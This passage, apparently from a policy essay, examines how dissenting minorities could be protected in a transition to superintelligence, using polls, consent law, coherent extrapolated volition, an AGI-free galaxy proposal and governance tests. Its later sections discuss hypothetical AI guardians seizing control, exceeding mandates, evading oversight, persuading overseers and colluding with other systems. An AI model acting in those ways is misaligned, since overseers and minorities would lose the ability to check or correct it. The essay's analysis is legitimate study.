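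Governments have since moved to loosen the rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could make it. Britain had kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but a 2025 law replaced it with rules that allow most automated decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human review.

California's privacy regulator has created an opt-out from automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026 but gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply, so there is hardly any evidence yet of people using the opt-out. The rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A business can refuse the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision.

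An appeal to a human judge would greatly help a dissenter in version C, the AI administration. It would help less if the judge consulted the same AI and nearly always agreed with it, which the Uber case suggests could happen. None of these rights would help a dissenter in version A, because a human employer can also prefer an enhanced applicant.

### Consent to changes in a shared environment

A government can keep a tax counter open for people who want one, but it can't provide a separate, unaltered river or mosquito population for each person who objects. The best-developed rule for such cases is free, prior and informed consent. A community must be able to decide without coercion, before work begins and with an adequate account of the consequences. The community gives or refuses consent collectively, so members who disagree with its decision are still bound by it.

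The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) forbids relocating indigenous peoples, or storing hazardous materials on their land, without their consent, so they can veto either. Before approving other projects that affect their land, states must consult them "in order to obtain" consent, which leaves open what happens if they refuse.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights made a similar distinction in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007). The Saramaka descend from Africans who escaped slavery and settled in the rainforest. Suriname had granted logging and mining concessions on their territory without properly consulting them. The court held that any such project requires consultation with the Saramaka, a reasonable share of the benefits for them and an independent assessment of its effects. For large projects with a major impact on the territory, Suriname must also obtain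 the Saramaka's consent according to their own customs. The ruling alone did not make the right effective, and more than a decade later Suriname had still not legally recognized their territory.

In 2009, James Anaya, the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous peoples, wrote that the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives them no general veto. He thought a significant, direct impact on their lives or territories creates a strong presumption against going ahead without their consent, which in some cases becomes a prohibition. This standard is vague, but it ties the strength of their right to refuse to the size of the harm.

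Gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population, are a harder case because animals cross borders. A drive that suppressed malaria mosquitoes might save many of the roughly 600,000 people who die of malaria each year, most of them young African children. It could also reach villages that never agreed to it. If 100 villages each independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance of them all agreeing would be 0.6%. Requiring every resident's consent would be even less realistic.

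The bioethicists Pamela Kolopack and James Lavery argued in 2017 that scientists testing gene-drive mosquitoes need individual consent from people who give blood, answer surveys or let researchers into their homes, but not from everyone who lives where the mosquitoes fly. They treat community approval as a separate requirement. In 2018, the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that, where appropriate, the consent or approval of affected indigenous peoples and local communities should be "sought or obtained" before a release. Because of the word "or", the agreement doesn't settle whether those communities can veto a release.

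The research project Target Malaria had to put these ideas into practice in Burkina Faso. It worked with linguists on a glossary for genetic terms that the local language lacked, and sought the agreement it needed from the village of Bana before releasing several thousand sterile modified mosquitoes there in 2019. These mosquitoes had no gene drive, but critics still questioned whether residents had understood enough to consent. In August 2025, shortly after another release without a gene drive, the national government, which had the final say, stopped the project.

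Whether a community should have a veto depends partly on what its refusal does to others. If the Saramaka refuse a mine, Suriname loses some revenue and can look for minerals elsewhere. If one village refuses a gene drive that would spread beyond its borders, it also decides for neighbouring villages whose children are dying of malaria. A self-limiting drive would ease this conflict, because one region could accept it without choosing for the whole continent.

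The 2 million dissenters resemble the Saramaka only where they have a territory or institutions of their own. A dissenting town could reasonably veto the use of version B's advisers in its schools and public offices. It would have a much weaker claim to stop their use everywhere, since the wider culture belongs to the other 8 million too.

### Paying people for what they lose

Where a veto would take too much from others, the majority could pay refusers instead. Nozick considers whether a society should let people cross one another's boundaries, for example by taking their property or injuring them, as long as they pay full compensation afterwards. One of his objections is that the person who crosses the boundary would keep all the gains from the exchange. If an owner would sell a field for 100 and it is worth 150 to a builder, the builder could take it, pay 100 and keep the surplus of 50.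 In a voluntary sale, the owner could have bargained for part of that surplus.

Another objection to permitting harm as long as it is compensated is that it would spread fear. If anyone could break a stranger's arm and pay for it, everyone would be anxious, and those who were never attacked would receive nothing for their anxiety. Nozick also recognises that some injuries cannot be compensated. He accepts that paying afterwards may be acceptable when negotiating with everyone first would cost too much.

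These objections apply to a gene drive or a secret programme of enhancement, which would affect people's bodies or surroundings without their consent. The objections don't show that supporters in version A owe dissenters anything for outcompeting them. On Nozick's theory, someone who wins a job by being better at it has crossed nobody's boundary. A case for compensation in version A therefore has to rest on something else, such as the principle that a country must make the right to refuse usable if it promises that right.

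In the adoption model, paying each dissenter 16% of income would reduce the initial cost of refusing from 36% to 20% of income, and all 2 million could continue to refuse. If everyone starts with the same income, this would cost each of the 8 million supporters 4%. Covering the dissenters' whole loss would cost each supporter 9%, and some supporters might then skip the procedure and collect the money.

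The timing of the payments matters more than their amount. If they began after the first year, nearly 1.1 million dissenters, most of those the payments were meant to protect, would already have had the irreversible procedure. A payment of only 4.8% of income would then be enough to keep the remaining 933,000 from giving in.

### Alternatives and limits on adopters

A publicly funded alternative can protect people better than a payment, because money is little use to someone who has nothing to spend it on. The human-run offices would cost 200 per person if only their 2 million users paid, but 40 if all 10 million adults did. Supporters would also get something for their 40, such as a working service when the AI system failed. The country could fund jobs, schools and clinics suited to unenhanced people in the same way. However, separate institutions could isolate dissenters, and second-rate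 services could in effect punish them for refusing.

A country could instead limit what adopters do with their advantage. An American law passed in 2008 forbids most employers to ask for workers' genetic information or use it in hiring. A similar rule could stop employers from asking whether an applicant has had the enhancement, but it wouldn't stop enhanced people from doing better in interviews. Quotas would be more effective. A country with 1,000 university places could reserve 200 for unenhanced applicants.

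Limits on enhanced people's advantages make most sense where one person's gain is another's loss, as with a fixed number of places, and little sense where the advantage helps third parties. Forcing an enhanced surgeon to work no better than an unenhanced colleague would protect the colleague's career but give patients worse care.

### What adopters can fairly refuse to pay

A pure veto denies supporters the enhancement, and all the other remedies use their money or restrict what they may do. A supporter who works as a nurse could reasonably ask why she should give up 4% of her income for a neighbour's convictions. Coachmen received no lifelong subsidy when other people bought cars. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that people with expensive tastes have no claim to extra resources merely because ordinary things don't satisfy them.

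The dissenters' best answer is that refusing put them at little disadvantage until the majority adopted the change. Unlike a taste for champagne, which was always expensive, an unenhanced brain used to be enough for almost any job. The coachmen could have given the same answer, so it can't be sufficient alone. But driving a car doesn't require permanently changing one's brain, and a coachman who learned to drive could later go back to horses. The claim to a subsidy is therefore strong when the only other way to earn a decent living is irreversible surgery. It is weaker for someone who merely dislikes online forms, since a paper form may be enough.

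The supporters' gains should also affect what they pay. At the start of the model, the dissenters' losses equal 9% of the supporters' combined income. If the enhancement makes the 8 million supporters more than 9% better off, they could cover those losses in full and still come out ahead. If their gain is smaller than that, it is less than the dissenters lose, and the supporters' objection that they can't afford compensation becomes an argument against the enhancement.

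## Proposals for protecting dissenters in a transition to superintelligence

A superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could quickly make all three transformations possible. The example assumes that 80% of adults want the change. Polls show much less support for superintelligence itself.

### Do majorities want superintelligence?

In the autumn of 2025, a public affairs firm asked 2,000 American adults about "superhuman AI", which would significantly outperform the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. 16% would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and a further 16%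 were ambiguous. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 5% wanted development as quickly as possible.

Newer polls have found similar results. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey in which 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

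Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a poll of 1,007 likely voters. They preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to such a ban by 66% to 21%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

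A ban that covers only superintelligence polls better. Common Dreams reports that 68% of likely voters supported a plan to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently, while 25% opposed it. The plan comes from a bill that two members of Congress announced on 3 September 2026, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. Respondents judged the pause and the ban together, so the figures don't show how many wanted the permanent ban.

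The roles in the example are reversed in these polls, where most Americans reject the course that companies are now following. A majority can elect a legislature that stops the companies, so it doesn't need an exemption. If Congress did pass a permanent ban, the dissenters would be people who want superintelligence, including some who are ill and hope it will cure them. A later Congress could lift the ban, but that wouldn't help any who had died in the meantime.

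The example could still come true. If scientists confirmed that superhuman AI was safe, the 34% who wanted confirmation might join the 32% who were supportive or ambiguous, bringing the total in favour to 66%. The 30% who say "never" would be 3 million of the country's 10 million adults.

### What "strong public buy-in" leaves open

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement has 71,390 signatures, according to its web page. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* cites a poll in which 69% agreed with a prohibition on much the same terms and 9% disagreed.

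The statement doesn't define buy-in. Bryson Gillette didn't count people who wanted proof of safety first as bought in, but they could count toward the statement's condition once that proof existed. Even then, 66% would fall just short of a two-thirds rule. It is also unclear which public has to agree. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so 80% of Americans would be roughly 3% of everyone a superintelligence might affect.

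Some objections are unrelated to safety. In the 2025 poll, 61% called the transformation of human society and values a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Even if the AI advisers in version B were perfectly safe and controllable, they could still bring about that transformation.

Until both conditions hold, the prohibition would give the public as a whole a veto, which protects a doubtful majority well. Once they hold, the statement provides no exemption or later vote for the minority who still object.

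### Coherent extrapolated volition

Other proposals would build protection for minorities into the AI's goals. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that designers who could give a superintelligence any goal should have it do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together".

Yudkowsky explains volition with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B because he wants the diamond. The AI would predict everyone's volition and act only where those volitions agree strongly enough. Yudkowsky calls this agreement coherence.

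Coherence increases when more people agree, and when they hold their wishes more strongly or for more settled reasons. It decreases when more people disagree, although muddled opposition reduces it less. So, unlike in a majority vote, a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference held by 10%.

Yudkowsky gives no formula for this, but a simple one could multiply the percentage of people on each side by the average strength of their wish, from 0 to 10. If the 60% have an average strength of 1 and the 10% have an average strength of 7, the totals are 60 and 70. In the country of 10 million, if the 80% who support the transformation have an average strength of 2 and the 20% who dissent have an average strength of 9, the totals are 160 and 180, so the AI would not carry out the transformation.

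The AI would also need more agreement to act than to block an action. Suppose it predicts, with 80% probability, that people in the very distant future will value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake. If the AI can't predict what humanity will decide, it should leave the options open. If people's volitions are too chaotic to predict at all, it should stop safely and visibly.

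This gives dissenters something like a veto, weighted by how much they care, but the veto belongs to the people they would become if they knew more and thought more. The AI might count a woman who refuses version C, the AI administration, as a supporter because it predicts that she would change her mind. Yudkowsky recognises this danger between humans. He says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over his protests. He thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions. One is to give a prediction less weight the harder it would be to explain to the person it concerns, especially when it favours action. Even with this precaution, the woman would have no way to check the AI's prediction about her.

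Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, recommends it only for developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a very complicated goal. It advises against trying this with the first advanced AI and favors building one that carries out a limited task instead.

### Minorities that few people want to protect

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised the case of an unpopular minority. People's volitions might disagree on whether to protect the group, persecute it or ignore it. The AI would then have no instruction to protect the group, leaving the majority free to attack it.

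A rule that makes it easy to stop an AI from acting doesn't limit what people can do. In version A, even if the AI declined to enhance anyone's brain, a parliament could still pass a law ordering human surgeons to do it. The 2 million need a guarantee that the AI or some other institution would intervene.

One reply is that people who knew more and had thought longer would probably agree to protect minorities. Protection might also follow from something else the AI did, such as preventing violence in general. Arbital is optimistic about animals for a similar reason: few people would gain much from hurting them in a world with superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly opposed cruelty should be decisive. This is plausible where the majority has little interest in the harm, but less reassuring where it hates the minority or believes it would gain a great deal by overriding them.

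Giving minorities more power has dangers too. In the original version of Bostrom's "parliamentary model" for settling moral disagreements, delegates for different views bargain, and if they fail to agree, a random draw picks one of them to decide everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out how a cruel minority could exploit this. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. If bargaining fails, each of the others faces a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −100:

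0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The others would therefore be better off accepting a future worth nothing to them than letting the talks fail, so the 1% could demand almost everything. In a note added to Arbital's account, Yudkowsky agreed that this is reason enough not to start from a random dictator.

A rule that gives more weight to strong feelings has to treat a wish to be left alone differently from a wish to control others. Dissenters who want to keep their own brains unchanged would easily qualify for protection, but it would be harder for those who want to stop 8 million other people from changing theirs.

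### A galaxy without AGI

A more concrete proposal comes from kh, a user of the online forum LessWrong. In *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, kh addresses anyone who might let an AI improve itself until it far surpasses humans ("fooming" is slang for this). Such a person should ensure that everyone now alive can choose to live without artificial general intelligence (AGI). The proposal has four main parts:

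- The AI sets aside a galaxy where AGI is banned forever, except for an AI that enforces the ban.
- Nothing from the rest of the universe can affect the galaxy, and people there probably can't observe what happens elsewhere.
- Those who choose the galaxy wake up on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible, with institutions that still work although many people are missing.
- AI influences the choice as little as possible. Ideally, the answer comes from the person as they were before AGI existed.

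The isolation has no humanitarian exception. If the inhabitants set up a vast system of torture or were about to kill themselves with engineered germs, nobody would intervene.

Giving the dissenters the galaxy would take very little from the rest of humanity. kh estimates that about ten galaxies are within reach for every person alive, and thinks a process that went well would give each person control of at least a thousandth of an equal share. That minimum is a hundredth of a galaxy, so 100 people could pool their shares to get a whole one. The 2 million dissenters would be entitled to 20,000 galaxies. Even if everyone alive claimed the minimum, 99.9% of the resources would remain for other uses.

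The rule about AI influence addresses the problem in version B, where advisers may change people's values before anyone asks what they want. A country could record every adult's answer before the transition and honour it afterward, since nobody can go back and ask them later. People who had since changed their minds wouldn't have to leave. The record would protect those whom an AI had talked out of leaving, as long as someone told them about it and they still had the right to use it.

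### Objections to the AGI-free galaxy

The galaxy would depend on an AI forever, and kh acknowledges that this AI would probably have to remain more capable than the inhabitants to enforce the ban. They would live without AI in their daily lives, but under a guardian they could never remove, which is what dissenters object to most in version C. The guardian would have a much narrower job than the administration, but it would still have to decide what counts as AGI, for example if people slowly added electronic parts to their brains until the parts did most of the thinking.

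A guardian might also develop other interests and take the galaxy for itself. kh replies that anyone who would trust a self-improving AI with the whole future has little reason to doubt that it could look after one galaxy. This is a good reply to optimists, but it gives dissenters who don't share that trust no reason to feel safe.

Even a guardian with only a 0.1% chance of failing each century would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a million years, though it would have a 99% chance of lasting 1,000. This favours a variant kh also considers, in which the ban ends after 100 or 1,000 years. A shorter ban would be easier to define and would let later generations decide about AI for themselves.

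A reader of the proposal also objects that humanity might split into millions or billions of galaxies according to how much AI each person could tolerate. The reader wants to shield people from AI without isolating them from other humans, whose company they may value. A dissenter whose husband and children chose the world with AI would have to choose between them and a life without AI. kh suggests that a person could branch into two copies, one for each world. But the copy in the AGI-free galaxy would still lose anyone who didn't send a copy there.

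Isolation would be hardest to justify to children. kh offers the choice to people alive now, but someone born in the galaxy could neither leave nor find out what life was like elsewhere. Kukathas's archipelago at least requires each community to let its members leave. A fairer version of kh's proposal would tell young adults about the other world and let them move there, although each departure would weaken the isolation that protects everyone else.

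kh thinks that nobody should start such a process of self-improvement, expects it to end in human extinction or disempowerment, and doubts that developers would manage to keep the promise. The proposal serves mainly as a test. Developers who aren't sure that their AI could keep one galaxy free of AI for trillions of years have a reason not to hand it everything else.

### Generosity, delay and caution

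The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that advanced AI could make "Paretotopian" outcomes possible, meaning futures that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present. He reasons that great abundance makes sharing more attractive than fighting. Suppose every tenfold increase in wealth adds one unit of well-being, and AI makes two equally rich groups a thousand times richer. Each gains 3 units if they share equally. A group that seized everything would gain 3.3 units. If a failed attempt left it no better off than today, it would need about a 91% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile.

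The 8 million would therefore have little to gain by taking the dissenters' share. But abundance can't increase everything people value. A dissenter in version C could become a thousand times richer and still be unable to vote out her government. If she would rather have the vote, she isn't among the "nearly everyone" who prefer the new arrangement. If 99% of the 10 million adults preferred it, 100,000 would not.

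*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, sets out criteria that policies should meet whatever moral theory one starts from. One is that everyone the transition puts at risk should receive some of the benefits, which would compensate people for the risk without requiring their consent to it. Another, magnanimity, favours granting wishes that would take only a tiny fraction of total resources and that few people would oppose except because of the resources required. A region with human courts might qualify, and so might kh's galaxy. But Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the paper doesn't specify necessary conditions, so a dissenter could argue that a policy was ungenerous but would find it hard to show that it had broken a rule.

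In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that laws and institutions from the period when AGI arrives could last for an extremely long time, partly because AI could keep enforcing them. He favours keeping options open, for instance by delaying decisions that are hard to reverse. He uses the word "viatopia" for a society that is well placed to reach a very good future, even though it hasn't yet settled what that future should be.

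This would help the 2 million for as long as the delay lasted. It might also help the 8 million, some of whom could regret a permanent choice. But a society can keep its own options open while closing those of a minority. If the country waited thirty years and then adopted version C permanently by an 80% vote, the dissenters would then be no better protected than if the country had adopted it immediately.

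AI companies can also try to make their models cautious. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. The company wants Claude to favour conduct that people with very different values could accept, and to treat unrecoverable outcomes as worse than bad ones that people can still correct. It says that decisions to give AIs irrevocable, high-stakes power call for extreme caution, and that it wants to avoid making them now where possible. It also forbids Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

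People could disagree about whether that last rule would cover version C. Supporters could argue that an honest 80% vote makes the administration legitimate. But Anthropic also asks whether power remains subject to meaningful checks, and a government that no election or court can remove does badly on that test. The constitution gives dissenters no enforceable rights. Anthropic can revise it, and other companies' models don't have to follow it.

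The table shows what each proposal would secure if it worked as intended.

| Proposal | Opt-out | Exit | Veto | Reversal | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition until public buy-in | No | No | For the public as a whole, until it agrees | Superintelligence stays unbuilt in the meantime | Scientists can establish beforehand that it is safe |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Only if people's volitions support it | Only if people's volitions support it | Weighted by strength, for predicted wishes | Options stay open where wishes are unpredictable | It can predict volitions and is fully aligned with them |
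| AGI-free galaxy | No | Yes, for people alive now | Over AGI in one galaxy | Only if the ban is temporary | It keeps a narrow promise, perhaps forever |
| Outcomes nearly everyone prefers | Possible, since it would be cheap | Possible | No | No | It creates abundance, and people can share it securely |
| Universal benefit and magnanimity | Favoured if cheap | Favoured if cheap | No | No | It leaves policymakers able to direct the benefits |
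| Keeping options open | No | No | No | Yes, while the delay lasts | People can still slow or redirect it |
| Claude's constitution | No | No | No | Favoured in the model's conduct | Training instils the values, and humans can still correct the model |

### Who could enforce the guarantee?

Dissenters in all of these proposals would rely on a promise they might be unable to enforce. Rost examines a more favourable case than they could count on, in which a superintelligence has one limited job, such as checking that countries comply with treaties. Human governments keep all their other powers. They can suspend or dissolve the AI, and must reauthorise it periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

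He applies six tests from political theory and AI safety research, and finds that the arrangement fails four of them for reasons that better engineering alone wouldn't remove. People couldn't follow the system's reasoning well enough to judge whether its decisions were justified. Its role would tend to grow. A failure could be catastrophic, because so much would depend on a single system. It would also dominate people in the philosopher Philip Pettit's sense, in which holding unchecked power over others is domination even if the power is never used. Whether the arrangement can pass the other two tests, accountability and correction, depends on unsolved technical problems.

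Rost argues that a formal override is insufficient if people cannot use it in practice. Suppose the 2 million have a legal right to unaltered schools. If an AI ran the police, the courts and the inspectorate, the 2 million could use that right only with the AI's cooperation.

Separate safeguards may also fail together. A central bank can be secretive and still answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders, but with a superintelligence, all these checks depend on whether the overseers can judge its work independently. If three independent checks each miss 10% of violations, all three will miss only 0.1%. If they rely on the same overseers, and those overseers can't understand what the AI did, all three could miss close to 10%, and adding a fourth check that relies on the same people would hardly help.

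The AI's powers could grow without anyone breaking the law. Rost describes legislatures that see how well the AI performs and give it one task after another, as well as emergencies in which it exceeds its mandate and gets approval afterward. A self-governing region of dissenters would face the same temptation. It might let the AI run its hospitals, then its tax office, and after fifteen years no longer have the officials it needed to refuse anything.

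Rost's tests give mixed results for existing institutions such as central banks and the European Commission. He offers this in reply to the objection that a superintelligence was bound to fail the tests because they come from democratic theory. He also accepts that the verdict on legitimacy would change if the AI's reasoning were merely hidden from people rather than beyond their understanding, because researchers might then find a way to reveal it.

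People can sometimes check whether an AI has kept a promise without understanding its reasoning. The 2 million could see whether an election took place, whether a human judge heard their case, or whether someone had operated on a person who refused. They would find it much harder to tell whether an adviser had gradually changed what their neighbours valued. Guarantees for versions A and C can therefore rest partly on facts that ordinary people can check. In version B, a ban on advisers in certain schools or towns would be easier to check than a promise that the advisers would influence nobody.

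Another conflict is between an off switch and the AI's promise to the 2 million. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But if the 8 million can switch the AI off or change its instructions whenever they like, they can also order it to break the promise. If the AI refuses such orders, the promise is safer, but people lose some of their ability to correct the AI, including when the promise itself turns out to be a mistake.

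A country could reduce this conflict by separating the power to stop the AI from the power to redirect it. Either the national parliament or an assembly of dissenters could suspend the AI's operations in the dissenters' region, while any change to the guarantee would need the approval of both. This would work only if human police, hospitals and courts could take over during a suspension. In kh's galaxy, a suspension would also halt enforcement of the ban on AGI, so the inhabitants would need their own means of enforcing it.

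The people who held these powers would be obvious targets for persuasion. In the experiments on policy questions, many opponents changed their minds after one conversation with an AI, so the dissenters' assembly should probably debate and vote on the guarantee without AI advice. It could still consult human experts, although many of them would have used AI.

Rost suggests using several superintelligent systems that check one another, which might keep a single failure from ruining the whole outcome. This would help the 2 million dissenters most if one of the systems answered to them and came from a different developer. It could warn them about violations that no human would notice. But they would still have to judge whether its warnings were true, and cooperating with one another might be easier for the systems than competing on behalf of people who couldn't tell which they were doing.
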